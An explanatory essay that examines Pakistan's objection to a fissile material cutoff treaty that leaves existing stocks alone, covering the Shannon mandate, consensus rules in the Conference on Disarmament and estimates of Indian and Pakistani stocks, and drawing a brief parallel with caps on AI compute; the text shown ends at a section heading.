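# Production cutoffs that leave existing stocks alone: Pakistan's objection and the parallel with AI compute caps

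## Stocks, production and the treaty that was never negotiated

A production cutoff is a ban on making more of something. It stops the flow (the quantity added each year) but leaves the stock (the quantity that already exists) unchanged. If one rival holds 100 units and another holds 10 when both stop producing, the first keeps a lead of 90 for as long as the goods last. The ban prevents the smaller holder from catching up and the larger one from pulling further ahead. Which of them loses more depends on how fast each was producing before the ban.

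The best-known case is the Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty (FMCT), a proposed ban on producing the explosive material at the core of nuclear weapons. It has been on diplomats' agenda since 1993, but they have never negotiated it. Pakistan has been the main obstacle for most of the time since 2009, arguing that such a ban would lock in India's lead in stocks.

Some proposals for limiting artificial intelligence would also restrict new production and leave existing stocks alone. An AI chip is a processor built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. In a training run, a developer uses thousands of these chips, often for weeks or months, to adjust a model until it performs well. The size of a run is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The run produces model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy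 of them and enough chips can run the model. Installed chips and finished weights are the stock, while new chips and new training runs are the flow. A compute cap, meaning a limit on the computing used to train AI or on the chips that may be made or held, can apply to either, and a cap on flow alone leaves today's owners with what they have.

### Two materials that keep

Fissile material is material that can sustain a nuclear explosion. The two common kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, has an appendix on how states make them.

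Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is U-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of U-235, typically by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors use fuel with up to 5 percent U-235. Uranium with 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapon makers usually go above 90 percent because a higher share allows a smaller explosive. The 20 percent line is partly a convention. The appendix cites studies showing that uranium enriched to more than 10 percent could make a practical weapon, though the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has historically used 20 percent as its threshold.

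Reactors produce plutonium when U-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant extracts it chemically, after which it is called separated plutonium. Spent fuel from the most common type of power reactor contains about 1 percent plutonium. Weapon designers prefer weapon-grade plutonium, which is more than 90 percent the isotope Pu-239. Ordinary power-reactor fuel yields reactor-grade plutonium, which is 50 to 60 percent Pu-239. Reactor-grade plutonium gives off more heat and radiation and is harder to work with, but it is usable even in a first-generation bomb design.

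Neither material decays fast enough to matter to a government. Pu-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and U-235 lasts far longer. Warheads age, but their owner can take out the material and refashion it. Britain stopped making HEU in 1962 and still has about 22 tonnes in or available for weapons. France has said that it will make new warheads, as necessary, from material it released when it shrank its arsenal in the 1990s, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, published in June 2026 by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. SIPRI's yearbook estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 600 warheads to about 620 during 2025, but lists Chinese production of both materials for weapons as having stopped by 1991. If those estimates are right, a cutoff in force since 1991 would not have prevented the increase.

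### What a cutoff would ban and permit

The treaty has no agreed text, but the proposals share a ban on producing fissile material "for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". Because the ban depends on purpose, countries could go on enriching uranium for power stations and separating plutonium for reactor fuel. Under the usual proposals, they could also make HEU for naval reactors. India already does so, at an estimated 30 to 45 percent enrichment, according to the IPFM experts' appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter. Russia stopped making HEU for weapons in Soviet times but still makes it for civilian and non-weapon military uses, which it could also continue.

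States have not even agreed on which material to ban. The United States has proposed counting HEU and almost all plutonium, while Russia would count only uranium with more than 90 percent U-235 and plutonium with more than 90 percent Pu-239. Russia's definition would leave much weapon-usable material outside the ban. Compliance would be difficult to check under either definition, because any country with a civil nuclear industry has some capability to produce fissile material, and inspectors would have to establish how a permitted plant's output was meant to be used.

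A plain cutoff would say nothing about material made before it took effect. Owners could keep it, or build new warheads with it.

### A mandate that left stocks open

President Bill Clinton proposed a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons at the United Nations in September 1993. That December, the UN General Assembly (1993) recommended in resolution 48/75 L that states negotiate a "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable treaty" banning such production. The resolution did not specify where the negotiations should take place. In January 1994 the Conference on Disarmament (CD), a negotiating body in Geneva that now has 65 member states, appointed the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find out how its members wanted to proceed. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, Shannon soon ran into the crucial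 political question of whether the treaty would include material already made.

Delegations agreed on the forum by the middle of 1994 but did not agree on a mandate until March 1995. Shannon (1995), in *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations*, set out a mandate of three short paragraphs, which called for a committee to negotiate a ban on "production" and did not mention stocks. According to the report, some delegations held that this wording allowed the committee to consider only future production. Others thought it also covered past production, meaning existing stocks. A third group wanted to discuss further issues too, such as how states manage the material they have. Shannon's solution was an understanding that the mandate "does not preclude any delegation from raising for consideration" any of these matters.

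The Shannon mandate deliberately left open whether the treaty would cover existing stocks, so delegations with strong and incompatible views could all accept it. Countries that wanted stocks included were free to argue for that in the negotiations, but their opponents had agreed only to listen. This postponed the dispute until the negotiations themselves, which gave any country that expected to lose there a reason to stop them from starting.

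The United States also contributed to the delay. From 2004, George W. Bush's administration maintained that such a treaty was not effectively verifiable and opposed a verification mechanism, contrary to the 1993 resolution and Shannon's text. Barack Obama reversed that position in April 2009.

Negotiations came closer the following month than at any other time this century. The Conference on Disarmament's *Decision for the establishment of a Programme of Work* (2009), adopted on 29 May, created four working groups. Three were only to discuss their subjects, which were nuclear disarmament, weapons in space and assurances to states without nuclear arms. The fourth, on fissile material, was to "negotiate a treaty" on the basis of the Shannon mandate. The old disagreement was there from the start. India's ambassador, Hamid Ali Rao, backed the fourth group but specified that its scope would be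 limited to future production, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CD adopts a programme of work*. Pakistan let the decision through, though its ambassador, Zamir Akram, called the plan "not perfect", according to Auner's *Pakistan Raises New Issues at Stalled CD* (early 2010).

The plan still needed chairs for the working groups and a timetable. A draft decision covered both, and specified that the consensus rule would apply inside the groups and that the chairs would rotate (UN Geneva, 2009). The members could not agree on it. In August, Japan observed that the Conference was unable to carry out its own consensus decision, and Britain complained that the obstruction was over a practical issue, since the policy had been settled in May (UN Geneva, 2009). The groups had still not begun work when the year ended, which Auner attributes in part to Pakistani concerns.

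The programme had covered only the 2009 session, so the Conference had to start again in January 2010. Akram delayed even the agenda by asking for missiles and regional conventional arms to be added. In February he told the Conference that the proposed treaty would widen the gap between Pakistan's stocks and India's. The Conference's secretary-general, Sergey Ordzhonikidze, described its progress as "not even zero, it was minus".

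### How one member can stop the talks

Rule 18 of the rules of procedure (Conference on Disarmament, 2022) requires the Conference to "conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus". In UN practice, consensus means that no state formally objects. This is a lower bar than unanimous approval, since a member can let a text pass without liking it. The Conference has trouble because its members must reach consensus so often. They must agree on a programme of work every year, and on the creation and mandate of any working group. In 2009 they also had to agree on who would chair the groups and when they would meet. A single objection can block any of these decisions, and whatever members agree lapses at the end of the session. Amending the rules also requires consensus.

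In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), Ebo and Prizeman, two officials of the UN's disarmament office, count more than 25 years without substantive negotiations in the Conference. They add that the consensus rule lets states "hide behind" the one delegation that breaks consensus, so that an objection several governments share looks like the stubbornness of one. Pakistan's public refusal has therefore spared other holders of fissile material from showing how much they want the FMCT.

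States have sometimes bypassed the Conference. When the Conference could not agree to adopt the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote, with India against. Russia accepted this only on condition that it set no precedent. In 2017 a separate UN conference adopted a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention, and no nuclear-weapon state took part. A vote can produce a treaty text, but it cannot make the countries that own the material sign, and a cutoff would have very little effect without the countries that produce material for weapons.

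For the FMCT, the General Assembly took a more modest step. It set up a group of experts from 25 states to meet in 2014 and 2015 and make recommendations on a treaty "but not negotiate" one, according to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute. That group also worked by consensus. The Conference on Disarmament still meets, and reported 29 formal plenary meetings in its 2025 session.

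Pakistan took over the presidency of the Conference on Disarmament, which rotates alphabetically, in August 2026, as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan assumes presidency of the United Nations Conference on Disarmament* (2026) reported. Its representative warned against blaming the Conference for the impasse, saying that a bus is not at fault if its passengers cannot agree where to go. Associated Press of Pakistan's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026) gives the supporting argument that the same body negotiated landmark treaties under essentially the same rules. This is a fair point about the 1990s, though the last of those treaties, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, had to be taken to the UN General Assembly for adoption because the Conference could not reach consensus on it.

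### Who holds the material, and who is still making it

IPFM estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of the HEU was in weapons or available for them. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of U-235 in HEU as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might make a bomb. If all 1,100 tonnes were 90 percent enriched, they would amount to about 40,000 significant quantities, compared with a world inventory of about 12,200 warheads.

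The proportions are reversed for plutonium. Only about 140 of the 570 tonnes is in weapons or available for them, because much of the rest came from civilian reprocessing, mainly in Britain and France. Whether material counts as available depends on its origin and its owner's promises, not its physical properties, and those promises can lapse. Russia pledged in a 2010 agreement with the United States to keep 25 tonnes of its weapons-programme plutonium out of military use. It formally left the agreement in October 2025, and the status of that plutonium is now uncertain. Only 165 of the 430 tonnes that IPFM counts as not directly available for weapons is under international safeguards or monitoring.

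The table lists the five states that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Its figures come from the appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter and cover material in weapons or available for them.

| State | HEU (tonnes) | HEU production for weapons ended | Plutonium (tonnes) | Military plutonium production ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 ± 120 | 1988 | 88 ± 8 | 2010 |
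| United States | 361 | 1992 | 38.4 | 1988 |
| France | 25 ± 6 | 1996 | 6 ± 1 | 1992 |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 1962 | 3.2 | 1995 |
| China | 14 ± 3 | 1987 | 2.9 ± 0.6 | 1991 |

Russia and the United States together own about 90 percent of the weapons plutonium. The five NPT nuclear-weapon states own about 98 percent of it and more than 99 percent of the highly enriched uranium. All five have stopped producing fissile material for weapons, and the largest holders stopped with far more than they needed. Russia has about 20 kilograms of plutonium for each warhead in its military stockpile, while China has less than 5, so a cutoff that didn't constrain Russia could in time limit China's build-up.

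Only countries outside this group still produce fissile material for weapons. India is making plutonium for weapons, and experts believe Israel is producing plutonium as well. North Korea can make both weapon-grade plutonium and HEU, though outsiders know little about its output. IPFM lists only Pakistan as currently producing both materials for weapons.

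## What Pakistan objects to, and the doubts about its motives

Since the 1990s, Pakistan's diplomats have opposed a cutoff that covers only future production. Their main reason is still that it would freeze the difference between India's fissile stocks and Pakistan's, which they call the asymmetry. They also complain that the treaty would place no burden on the largest holders, that it would not disarm anyone, and that nuclear exporters have given India special treatment. Pakistani statements often combine these complaints in a few lines, but each depends on different facts, so a concession that addresses one could leave the others unresolved.

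### The position since 2010

In January 2010 Pakistan's National Command Authority, which manages the country's nuclear weapons, announced that its stance on the treaty would depend on "national security interests and the objectives of strategic stability in South Asia". Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva then said the country could not accept the start of negotiations "in the foreseeable future", according to IPFM's *Pakistan has blocked the start of talks*.

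Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, explained his country's position to the Conference on Disarmament in February, in a speech summarised in UN Geneva's *Secretary-General of the Conference Urges All Countries to Show Flexibility*. He said that nobody had taken effective steps to reverse proliferation in South Asia after India's nuclear tests of 1974 and 1998. India had rejected the Strategic Restraint Regime that Pakistan proposed in 1998, and had announced a doctrine that, by his account, aimed at 400 weapons. Pakistan, he said, had to respond to capabilities, not intentions.

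Akram then listed four concerns about the FMCT. First, countries that had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with India would supply it with fissile material, so India could keep its own for weapons. Second, India might secretly divert the imported material, because inspections were not foolproof. Third, this would widen the asymmetry between India and Pakistan. Fourth, the treaty would ban only future production, so it would be a non-proliferation measure rather than a step towards disarmament.

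Pakistan's position hardened in January 2011, after the United States called for India's eventual admission to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose member countries set common rules for their nuclear exports. Crail reports in *Pakistan's Nuclear Buildup Vexes FMCT Talks* that Akram called this an "irresponsible undertaking" and warned that Pakistan would "be forced to take measures to ensure the credibility of its deterrence".

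On 5 June 2014 Akram told the Conference that Pakistan wanted the treaty to leave material already in weapons to a future convention on nuclear disarmament. Governments would either put material set aside for warheads but not yet used under safeguards, meaning inspections to check that nobody turns it into weapons, or reduce it, through "mutual and balanced reductions", to the minimum needed to maintain their arsenals. They would also put material from retired warheads and from civil and naval programmes under safeguards. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center in Washington, quoted the statement at length in Arms Control Wonk's *Will Pakistan and India Break the Fissile Material Deadlock?* (2014).

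In 2015, Pakistan proposed a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT), its name for a treaty that includes stocks, in an official Conference document. The next year it told the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, that it could not accept any conclusions from the "ill-advised" 25-state expert group on the FMCT. Pakistan had voted against creating the group and had no seat on it.

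Pakistan later turned against the Shannon mandate itself, calling it "no longer valid" in March 2024. That October its deputy ambassador in New York, Usman Jadoon, told the First Committee that a treaty limited to future production would be a "non-starter", according to APP's *Pakistan rejects as 'flawed' proposed treaty banning production of fissile material*. In autumn 2025 Pakistan voted against one paragraph of the First Committee's annual resolution on the Conference, though it supported the resolution as a whole. The paragraph called on the Conference to adopt a programme of work bearing in mind the 2009 one. Explaining its vote, Pakistan said that the reference to 2009 had first appeared in 2011 and that it had joined the consensus in later years despite its reservations. It now held that the Shannon mandate had "outlived its utility" and that the 2009 programme could not be the basis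 for any future work.

Pakistan added that the Conference had done substantive work in 2018, 2022 and 2025 because it had moved away from the 2009 programme. That is a modest standard of success, since the Conference negotiated no treaty in any of those years.

Pakistan also increased its demands when it rejected the mandate. Shannon's understanding had allowed every delegation to argue for including stocks once talks began, but Pakistan now wants a mandate that settles the point beforehand. It referred to its proposal for such a mandate at the Conference's high-level meetings in February 2026, according to *High-Level Segment of Conference on Disarmament (CD) 2026* (Khan, 2026), a paper from the Center for International Strategic Studies in Islamabad.

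Pakistan took over the presidency of the Conference on 17 August 2026. The announcement from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) listed the nuclear arms race, the prevention of nuclear war and weapons in space among the key issues on the agenda, but did not mention a fissile material treaty. The president's duties included steering negotiations on the Conference's annual report and the corresponding First Committee resolution, so Pakistan was now leading work on the yearly text it had partly opposed in 2025.

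Pakistan's complaints at the UN that October were largely about India. Its permanent representative, Tahir Hussain Andrabi, blamed instability in South Asia on India's military doctrine and expansion, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan urges UN to halt arms race, calls for Kashmir talks* (2026). Pakistan also warned that discriminatory waivers and selective safeguards were undermining the non-proliferation system, according to Sputnik Arabic's *Pakistan warns of the undermining of the nuclear non-proliferation regime* (2026).

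### The security argument

Pakistan's central claim is that a cutoff would make it less safe. For this to be true, India must have more usable material than Pakistan, the gap must be large enough to weaken Pakistan's deterrent, and a cutoff must preserve that gap. The claim also depends on a premise that Akram did not state in 2010, that if both countries keep producing, the gap will shrink or at least do less harm than it would under a treaty.

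Akram's own concerns count against that fourth premise. If imported fuel lets India put more of its own uranium into weapons, the gap will grow for as long as India is allowed to keep producing. An effective cutoff would stop this. Under a treaty, the imports could hurt Pakistan only if India built up its stock before the ban took effect or cheated afterwards, and Pakistan could ask for strict inspections in negotiations to address the risk of cheating. Krepon made a similar point about the long run. He wrote that Pakistan "cannot hold its own against an economic powerhouse like India" if India decides to increase military production, and asked why Pakistan would insist on terms that gave India more time to do so.

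India's large stock of separated reactor-grade plutonium, which is not under safeguards, may explain Pakistan's objection. IPFM suggested in 2010 that this stock was the source of the disparity Pakistani officials perceived. India intended the plutonium as fuel for breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium as they run, but it could use the material in weapons. A cutoff that covered only new production would let India keep it. If Pakistan counts it as a weapons stock, much of the gap already exists, and Pakistan can offset it only by continuing to produce. The argument therefore depends on how much of that plutonium belongs in the comparison and how fast each country is producing fissile material.

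The importance of the gap with India's stocks also depends on how much Pakistan needs. IPFM wrote that Pakistan had long insisted on strategic parity with India, including in fissile stocks, but Pakistani officials usually say that they want a "credible minimum" deterrent. Any gap would be a problem for a country that wants parity, while one that wants only a minimum deterrent should worry if India's extra warheads could stop it from retaliating, for instance by destroying its weapons first. Crail observed in 2011 that it was unclear what Pakistan's minimum entailed, and without a definition nobody outside the government can say when Pakistan would have enough.

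### Undiminished security

Pakistan supports its position with a principle that the UN General Assembly adopted at its first special session on disarmament in 1978. The session's Final Document calls for disarmament measures to be equitable and balanced, so that they protect each state's right to security and give no state or group of states an advantage at any stage. The goal at every stage is "undiminished security at the lowest possible level of armaments and military forces". In the First Committee on 10 October 2025, Pakistan's ambassador in Geneva quoted the session's assurance that "every state has an equal right to security" and said the cutoff disregarded the security needs of others (Ahmad, 2025, *Statement by Permanent Representative of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva*). In another statement, Pakistan asked for a treaty that "results in equal and undiminished security for all states".

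The words "at any stage" in the 1978 principle support Pakistan's objection. Supporters of a cutoff often present it as a first step, with reductions to follow. If that first step gives India an advantage, then under the principle the promise of later reductions does not make up for it.

But the principle sets no baseline for judging a treaty. India and Pakistan would have the same stocks the day after a cutoff took effect as the day before, and neither would have gained. Pakistan would be worse off only compared with a future in which it kept producing and narrowed the gap. This comparison relies on the same unstated premise as the security argument. The principle also requires security at the lowest possible level of armaments, which is an awkward standard for India and Pakistan because both are still making plutonium for weapons.

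### The fairness argument

Ahmad called the cutoff "cost-free for its proponents". Maleeha Lodhi, an earlier Pakistani ambassador to the UN, similarly said that it would harm the security of some states without burdening those with the largest stocks, Dawn reported. Jadoon explained in 2024 that the states pushing for the treaty did not need to produce more because they already had tonnes of excess material.

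This complaint would stand even if India had no fissile material. It is that the treaty's main proponents would give up nothing they wanted, while Pakistan would have to close working plants. That is mostly true of the United States, Russia, Britain and France, which all stopped producing fissile material for weapons long ago. Under a treaty they would lose the legal option of starting again and would probably have to accept inspections, but those are small sacrifices for countries with more fissile material than they need.

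The description fits China less well, because its stock is small and it has kept the option of producing more. According to Khan, the American representative told the Conference in February 2026 that China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states without a moratorium on such production.

India is making plutonium for weapons and, like Pakistan, would have to stop under a cutoff, so the treaty would not be "cost-free" for India. Pakistan's fairness argument is therefore mainly a complaint about the older nuclear powers, while its security argument is about India. Pakistani statements that combine the two can give the impression that India would give up nothing.

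Any ban falls hardest on those still doing what it forbids, and that is not always unfair. A factory that has already stopped polluting loses nothing when its neighbours have to stop too. A fissile material cutoff is different because the early producers would be asking Pakistan to give up an activity whose products they intended to keep. This is a reasonable objection to their tone, and perhaps to their motives. Whether it is a reason to refuse the treaty depends on whether Pakistan would be safer without one, since a country can gain from a bargain in which others give up less.

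### The disarmament argument

A cutoff would not dismantle any warheads, so Pakistan concludes that it would have "no added value for nuclear disarmament", as Jadoon put it in 2024. Lodhi went further and denied that the treaty would cap the number of nuclear weapons.

Japan's ambassador, Akio Suda, disputed this when Akram made the point in February 2010. Suda called the treaty an indispensable step towards disarmament that would enable further reductions in the total number of weapons. Helmut Hoffmann of Germany agreed that it would have a disarmament effect. Akram replied that if the treaty really was a disarmament step, its supporters should agree to reduce existing stocks as well as negotiate a ban on future production.

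Both sides are partly right. Lodhi was right about Russia, which has a large surplus, but a cutoff would impose a real limit on a country with little material to spare. Japan's claim has a more practical basis, since governments have little reason to destroy material while their rivals are free to make more.

Pakistan's own June 2014 proposal would not remove existing warheads either, because it would leave the material inside them until some future convention. It would still go further than a plain cutoff by stopping owners from turning most of their unused material into new weapons. Krepon noted that exempting material already in weapons could encourage governments to put their spare material into warheads before the treaty took effect. He also thought that no other nuclear-armed state would accept positions that exempted Pakistan's past production while covering the stocks of others.

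### The exemption for India

The fourth argument is about how the governments that want the treaty have behaved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had long restricted sales to countries that keep part of their nuclear industry outside international safeguards, as both India and Pakistan do. In 2008 its members lifted the restrictions for India but not for Pakistan. Akram told the Conference that the resulting cooperation agreements broke the suppliers' own commitments and Article I of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that these countries had reduced the non-proliferation system "to a farce". He blamed them, not Pakistan, for the deadlock.

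Akram's legal claim was a stretch. The passage of Article I that he cited forbids the transfer of nuclear weapons and explosive devices, and reactor fuel is neither. His claim depended on the further argument that imported fuel frees Indian uranium for bombs. His complaint about double standards is stronger. He supported it by quoting Krepon, who had called it an unfortunate fact that the biggest potential profit takers in nuclear commerce were the permanent members of the Security Council. India's ambassador, Hamid Ali Rao, answered that India had an "impeccable" non-proliferation record. The word was pointed, since the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

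The waiver supports Pakistan's security argument, since cheaper foreign fuel may allow India a larger weapons programme. Pakistan also objects to the waiver as unequal treatment, a grievance that doesn't depend on stocks. Equal access to nuclear trade would remedy that grievance but would not narrow the gap with India, and a treaty covering all existing material could leave India's trading privileges as they were.

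Pakistan has also raised this grievance separately from the FMCT. In October 2025, Jadoon complained to the First Committee about discriminatory waivers and India's expanding stocks outside safeguards, according to APP's *Non-proliferation regime undermined by discriminatory waivers amid growing nuclear dangers*. A year later, Pakistan asked the UN for fair access to civil nuclear technology, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for equitable, non-discriminatory civil nuclear cooperation at UN* (2026).

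### Who else wants stocks covered

Pakistan is the only state that has openly blocked the talks since 2009, but others also dislike a cutoff that leaves existing stocks alone. Crail reported in 2011 that several other members of the Conference, mostly developing countries, wanted existing stocks included. Krepon likewise found that non-aligned members thought a cutoff was not ambitious enough. In 2025, Cuba abstained on the First Committee's decision about the treaty, explaining that banning only production would be insufficient, according to a United Nations transcript.

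Most of these governments have no nuclear weapons, so they have no gap to worry about. They want stocks included because they want the nuclear powers to disarm, and they have no particular interest in the balance between India and Pakistan. They would have reason to be disappointed with a treaty like Pakistan's 2014 proposal, which does not cover weapons. None of them has used the consensus rule to stop the talks over this issue since 2009, so they evidently regard the omission of stocks as something to argue about in negotiations.

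Most countries with nuclear weapons, including India, insist on a ban that does not cover existing stocks. India has called for negotiations to begin immediately on the basis of the Shannon mandate.

### The charge of playing for time

Some diplomats and analysts doubt that the asymmetry is Pakistan's real reason. They point first to Pakistan's acceptance of the programme of work in May 2009, which it had reversed by the following January. Akram said Pakistan did not block the programme because a change of leadership in "one of the major powers", clearly the United States, had raised hopes that Washington would show restraint in its nuclear dealings with India. But opponents of the India deal became its "ardent proponents" after joining the new US government, he said, and by June 2009 Pakistan had concluded that the deal was part of "a larger dangerous strategic design".

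This account is coherent, but it fits the discrimination argument better than the security argument. The suppliers' waiver dated from 2008, and Akram himself said that Pakistan had made its position on stocks "crystal clear" in the 1990s, so neither was new in May 2009. India had also stated on the day of the decision that the treaty would cover only future production. If covering stocks was a fixed condition for Pakistan, it had good reason to object then. However, the Shannon mandate left the treaty's scope open, so agreeing to negotiate did not mean agreeing to a cutoff that left existing stocks alone.

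Other delegations asked why Pakistan would not negotiate on those terms again. Ordzhonikidze, the Conference's secretary-general, pointed out that members had not yet considered even the first article of a treaty, and he found it very hard to see how a programme of work could harm anyone's security. Germany's ambassador said the four-power talks over Berlin would have led nowhere if the parties had tried to clear up all their objections beforehand. Akram answered that entering talks without knowing their purpose would be like going down a blind alley "in total darkness". Pakistan repeated the point in 2016, when it demanded "absolute clarity" about a treaty's scope before substantive work began.

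Pakistan could have blocked a finished text in the Conference or refused to sign it. But it might still have worried that the General Assembly would adopt a completed FMCT anyway, as it had adopted the nuclear test ban over India's opposition. Such a treaty would not bind Pakistan, but it would put Pakistan under much more pressure than a negotiation that had never started.

A second ground for suspicion is that each year without a treaty let Pakistan make plutonium for several more warheads, and it was expanding its capacity in the meantime. Crail reported that the two reactors operating at its Khushab complex at the start of 2011 made an estimated 22 kilograms of plutonium a year between them, enough for up to four weapons. Pakistan had begun a third reactor there in 2006, and satellite images showed that it had recently started on a fourth. If the new reactors matched the old ones, they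 would double the output.

Pakistan began work on its third reactor two years before the suppliers exempted India, so the waiver Pakistan cites cannot have been the original reason for the expansion. Crail's explanation is that Pakistan was moving from larger weapons based on HEU to compact ones based on plutonium. A cutoff around 2010 would have come halfway through that change, giving Pakistan a reason to delay the treaty even if its total stock had been as valuable as India's.

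Pakistani officials deny that they want an arms race. Abdul Basit, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said in February 2011 that Pakistan was "mindful of the need to avoid an arms race with India" and held to its policy of a credible minimum deterrent. Andrabi told the General Assembly in October 2026 that Pakistan did not seek an arms race but would maintain its defences according to its needs. These assurances are hard to test while Pakistan does not say how many weapons would be enough.

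In 2014, Krepon considered two explanations for Pakistan's stance. Its nuclear planners might feel fairly comfortable about the competition in the near term, and would change their stance once they had enough material or began to worry about falling behind. Or they might truly believe their worst case, in which India used eight unsafeguarded power reactors to make material for bombs and ran its breeder reactors far more efficiently than other countries had managed. Krepon thought that scenario "completely over the top". Since then, Pakistan has rejected the Shannon mandate and voted against the reference to the 2009 programme. It has shown no sign of the change Krepon described in his first explanation, though that could be because it does not yet think it has enough material.

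### Others behind the veto

Pakistan denies that it alone is responsible for the deadlock. According to Dawn, Akram told the First Committee that there was also no consensus on nuclear disarmament or the other main items on the Conference's agenda. In February 2010 he reminded Ordzhonikidze that the Conference had been stuck for twelve years, while Pakistan had been inflexible for only "some months". That defence has weakened because Pakistan has since objected for longer than those twelve years. In a more recent statement, Pakistan (2025) called the UN's disarmament bodies "fundamentally sound" and attributed their poor results to mistrust, arms races and conflict.

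Several governments may be content with the deadlock. China sided with Pakistan in 2010 against moving the negotiations out of the Conference, and in February 2011 both skipped expert talks that Australia and Japan had arranged in Geneva. Krepon found little enthusiasm for a ban in Russia or China. India has called for immediate negotiations, but it was increasing its own production capacity in 2014, and it can support a ban without having to stop production as long as Pakistan prevents one. Israel also benefits from the delay.

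None of this proves that these states would block the treaty themselves. China may have stayed away from the expert talks because of its stated view that their conclusions had no standing in the Conference. If Pakistan withdrew its objection and treaty negotiations still failed to start, its critics would have to admit that Pakistan was never the only obstacle.

### Why motive does not settle the matter

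The case for Pakistan's security argument has to rest on estimates of fissile material and production rates, whatever Pakistan's reasons for making it. A cutoff could lock in a dangerous gap even if Pakistan has been stalling. Pakistan's planners could also sincerely believe the argument and be wrong about India's stocks.

Both sides of the debate over Pakistan's motives can cite the Khushab reactors as evidence. A country that was behind and sincerely feared being frozen there would block the treaty and build reactors to catch up, but a country that was level or ahead would do the same to stay that way. Telling the two apart requires knowing how much fissile material each country had when it made its choices and how fast it was adding to its stockpile.

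Motive matters more to a diplomat deciding what to offer. If Pakistan's main concern is the gap between its stocks and India's, a treaty that dealt credibly with India's existing material should bring it to the table. If its main grievance is the waiver, it may care more about access to nuclear trade. And if it wants more plutonium first, it could find fault with any mandate until it had enough. No government has tested this by offering Pakistan negotiations on a treaty guaranteed to cover existing stocks. India and most other nuclear-armed states would have to agree to those terms, and they have so far refused to include stocks at all.

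## How large the gap with India is, and whether a cutoff would freeze it

Outsiders can roughly check two claims in Pakistan's security argument. The first is that India has more fissile material than Pakistan, by a margin that matters. The second is that a cutoff would preserve a gap that Pakistan would otherwise narrow. Neither government publishes its stocks, so both claims rest on estimates by a few independent groups. Whether the first is true depends almost entirely on how to classify one stock of Indian plutonium.

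### The two stocks

The table gives estimates in tonnes for the start of 2024 and of 2025. The 2024 figures come from the India and Pakistan entries in IPFM's *Countries*, and the 2025 figures come from the IPFM experts' appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter.

| Material | India, 2024 | India, 2025 | Pakistan, 2024 | Pakistan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade plutonium | 0.70 ± 0.16 | 0.73 ± 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.62 ± 0.21 |
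| Highly enriched uranium | 5.7 ± 2 | 6.1 ± 2.4 | 5.3 ± 1.5 | 5.5 ± 1.6 |
| Reactor-grade plutonium outside safeguards | 9.9 ± 5.3 | 11 ± 6 | none listed | none listed |

The two uranium figures are similar but refer to different materials. Pakistan's HEU is about 90 percent U-235 and meant for weapons, while the estimate for India assumes uranium enriched to 30 percent for submarine fuel. India also has 0.4 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium under IAEA safeguards, which is not included in the table.

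The error ranges are wide enough that Pakistan may already have more weapon-grade plutonium than India. India's stock could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.90 tonnes, and Pakistan's from 0.41 to 0.83. India's stock of reactor-grade plutonium could be anywhere from 5 to 17 tonnes.

Albright (2015), in *Pakistan's Inventory of Weapon-Grade Uranium and Weapon-Grade Plutonium Dedicated to Nuclear Weapons*, reconstructed Pakistan's uranium output partly from a sales video that A. Q. Khan's smuggling network had given to Libya. The video showed a hall at the Kahuta enrichment plant in about 2000, and an IAEA expert judged that it held 8,000 to 10,000 centrifuges. Albright added 2,600 to 3,300 machines for the later stages of enrichment and credited every machine with 5 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year, for a total of 53,000 to 66,500. Papers from the Khan network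 implied that Pakistan needed 300 to 380 units for each kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, so the plant could make roughly 140 to 220 kilograms a year. Albright assumed that Kahuta had only one such hall but acknowledged that it might have had two.

Ten years later the IPFM experts estimate Kahuta's capacity at only 30,000 to 45,000 units a year and give no capacity figure for a second plant at Gadwal. IPFM also warns that doubts about Pakistan's uranium supply and Kahuta's operating history make its figure less reliable.

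Warhead counts are a separate kind of estimate, because analysts base them on missiles, aircraft and bases as well as on fissile material. Kristensen and Korda put India at about 190 warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan at about 170. India's figure has risen from about 172 in September 2024 (Federation of American Scientists, 2024), while the Federation's figure for Pakistan did not change between 2023 and 2025.

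### From tonnes to warheads

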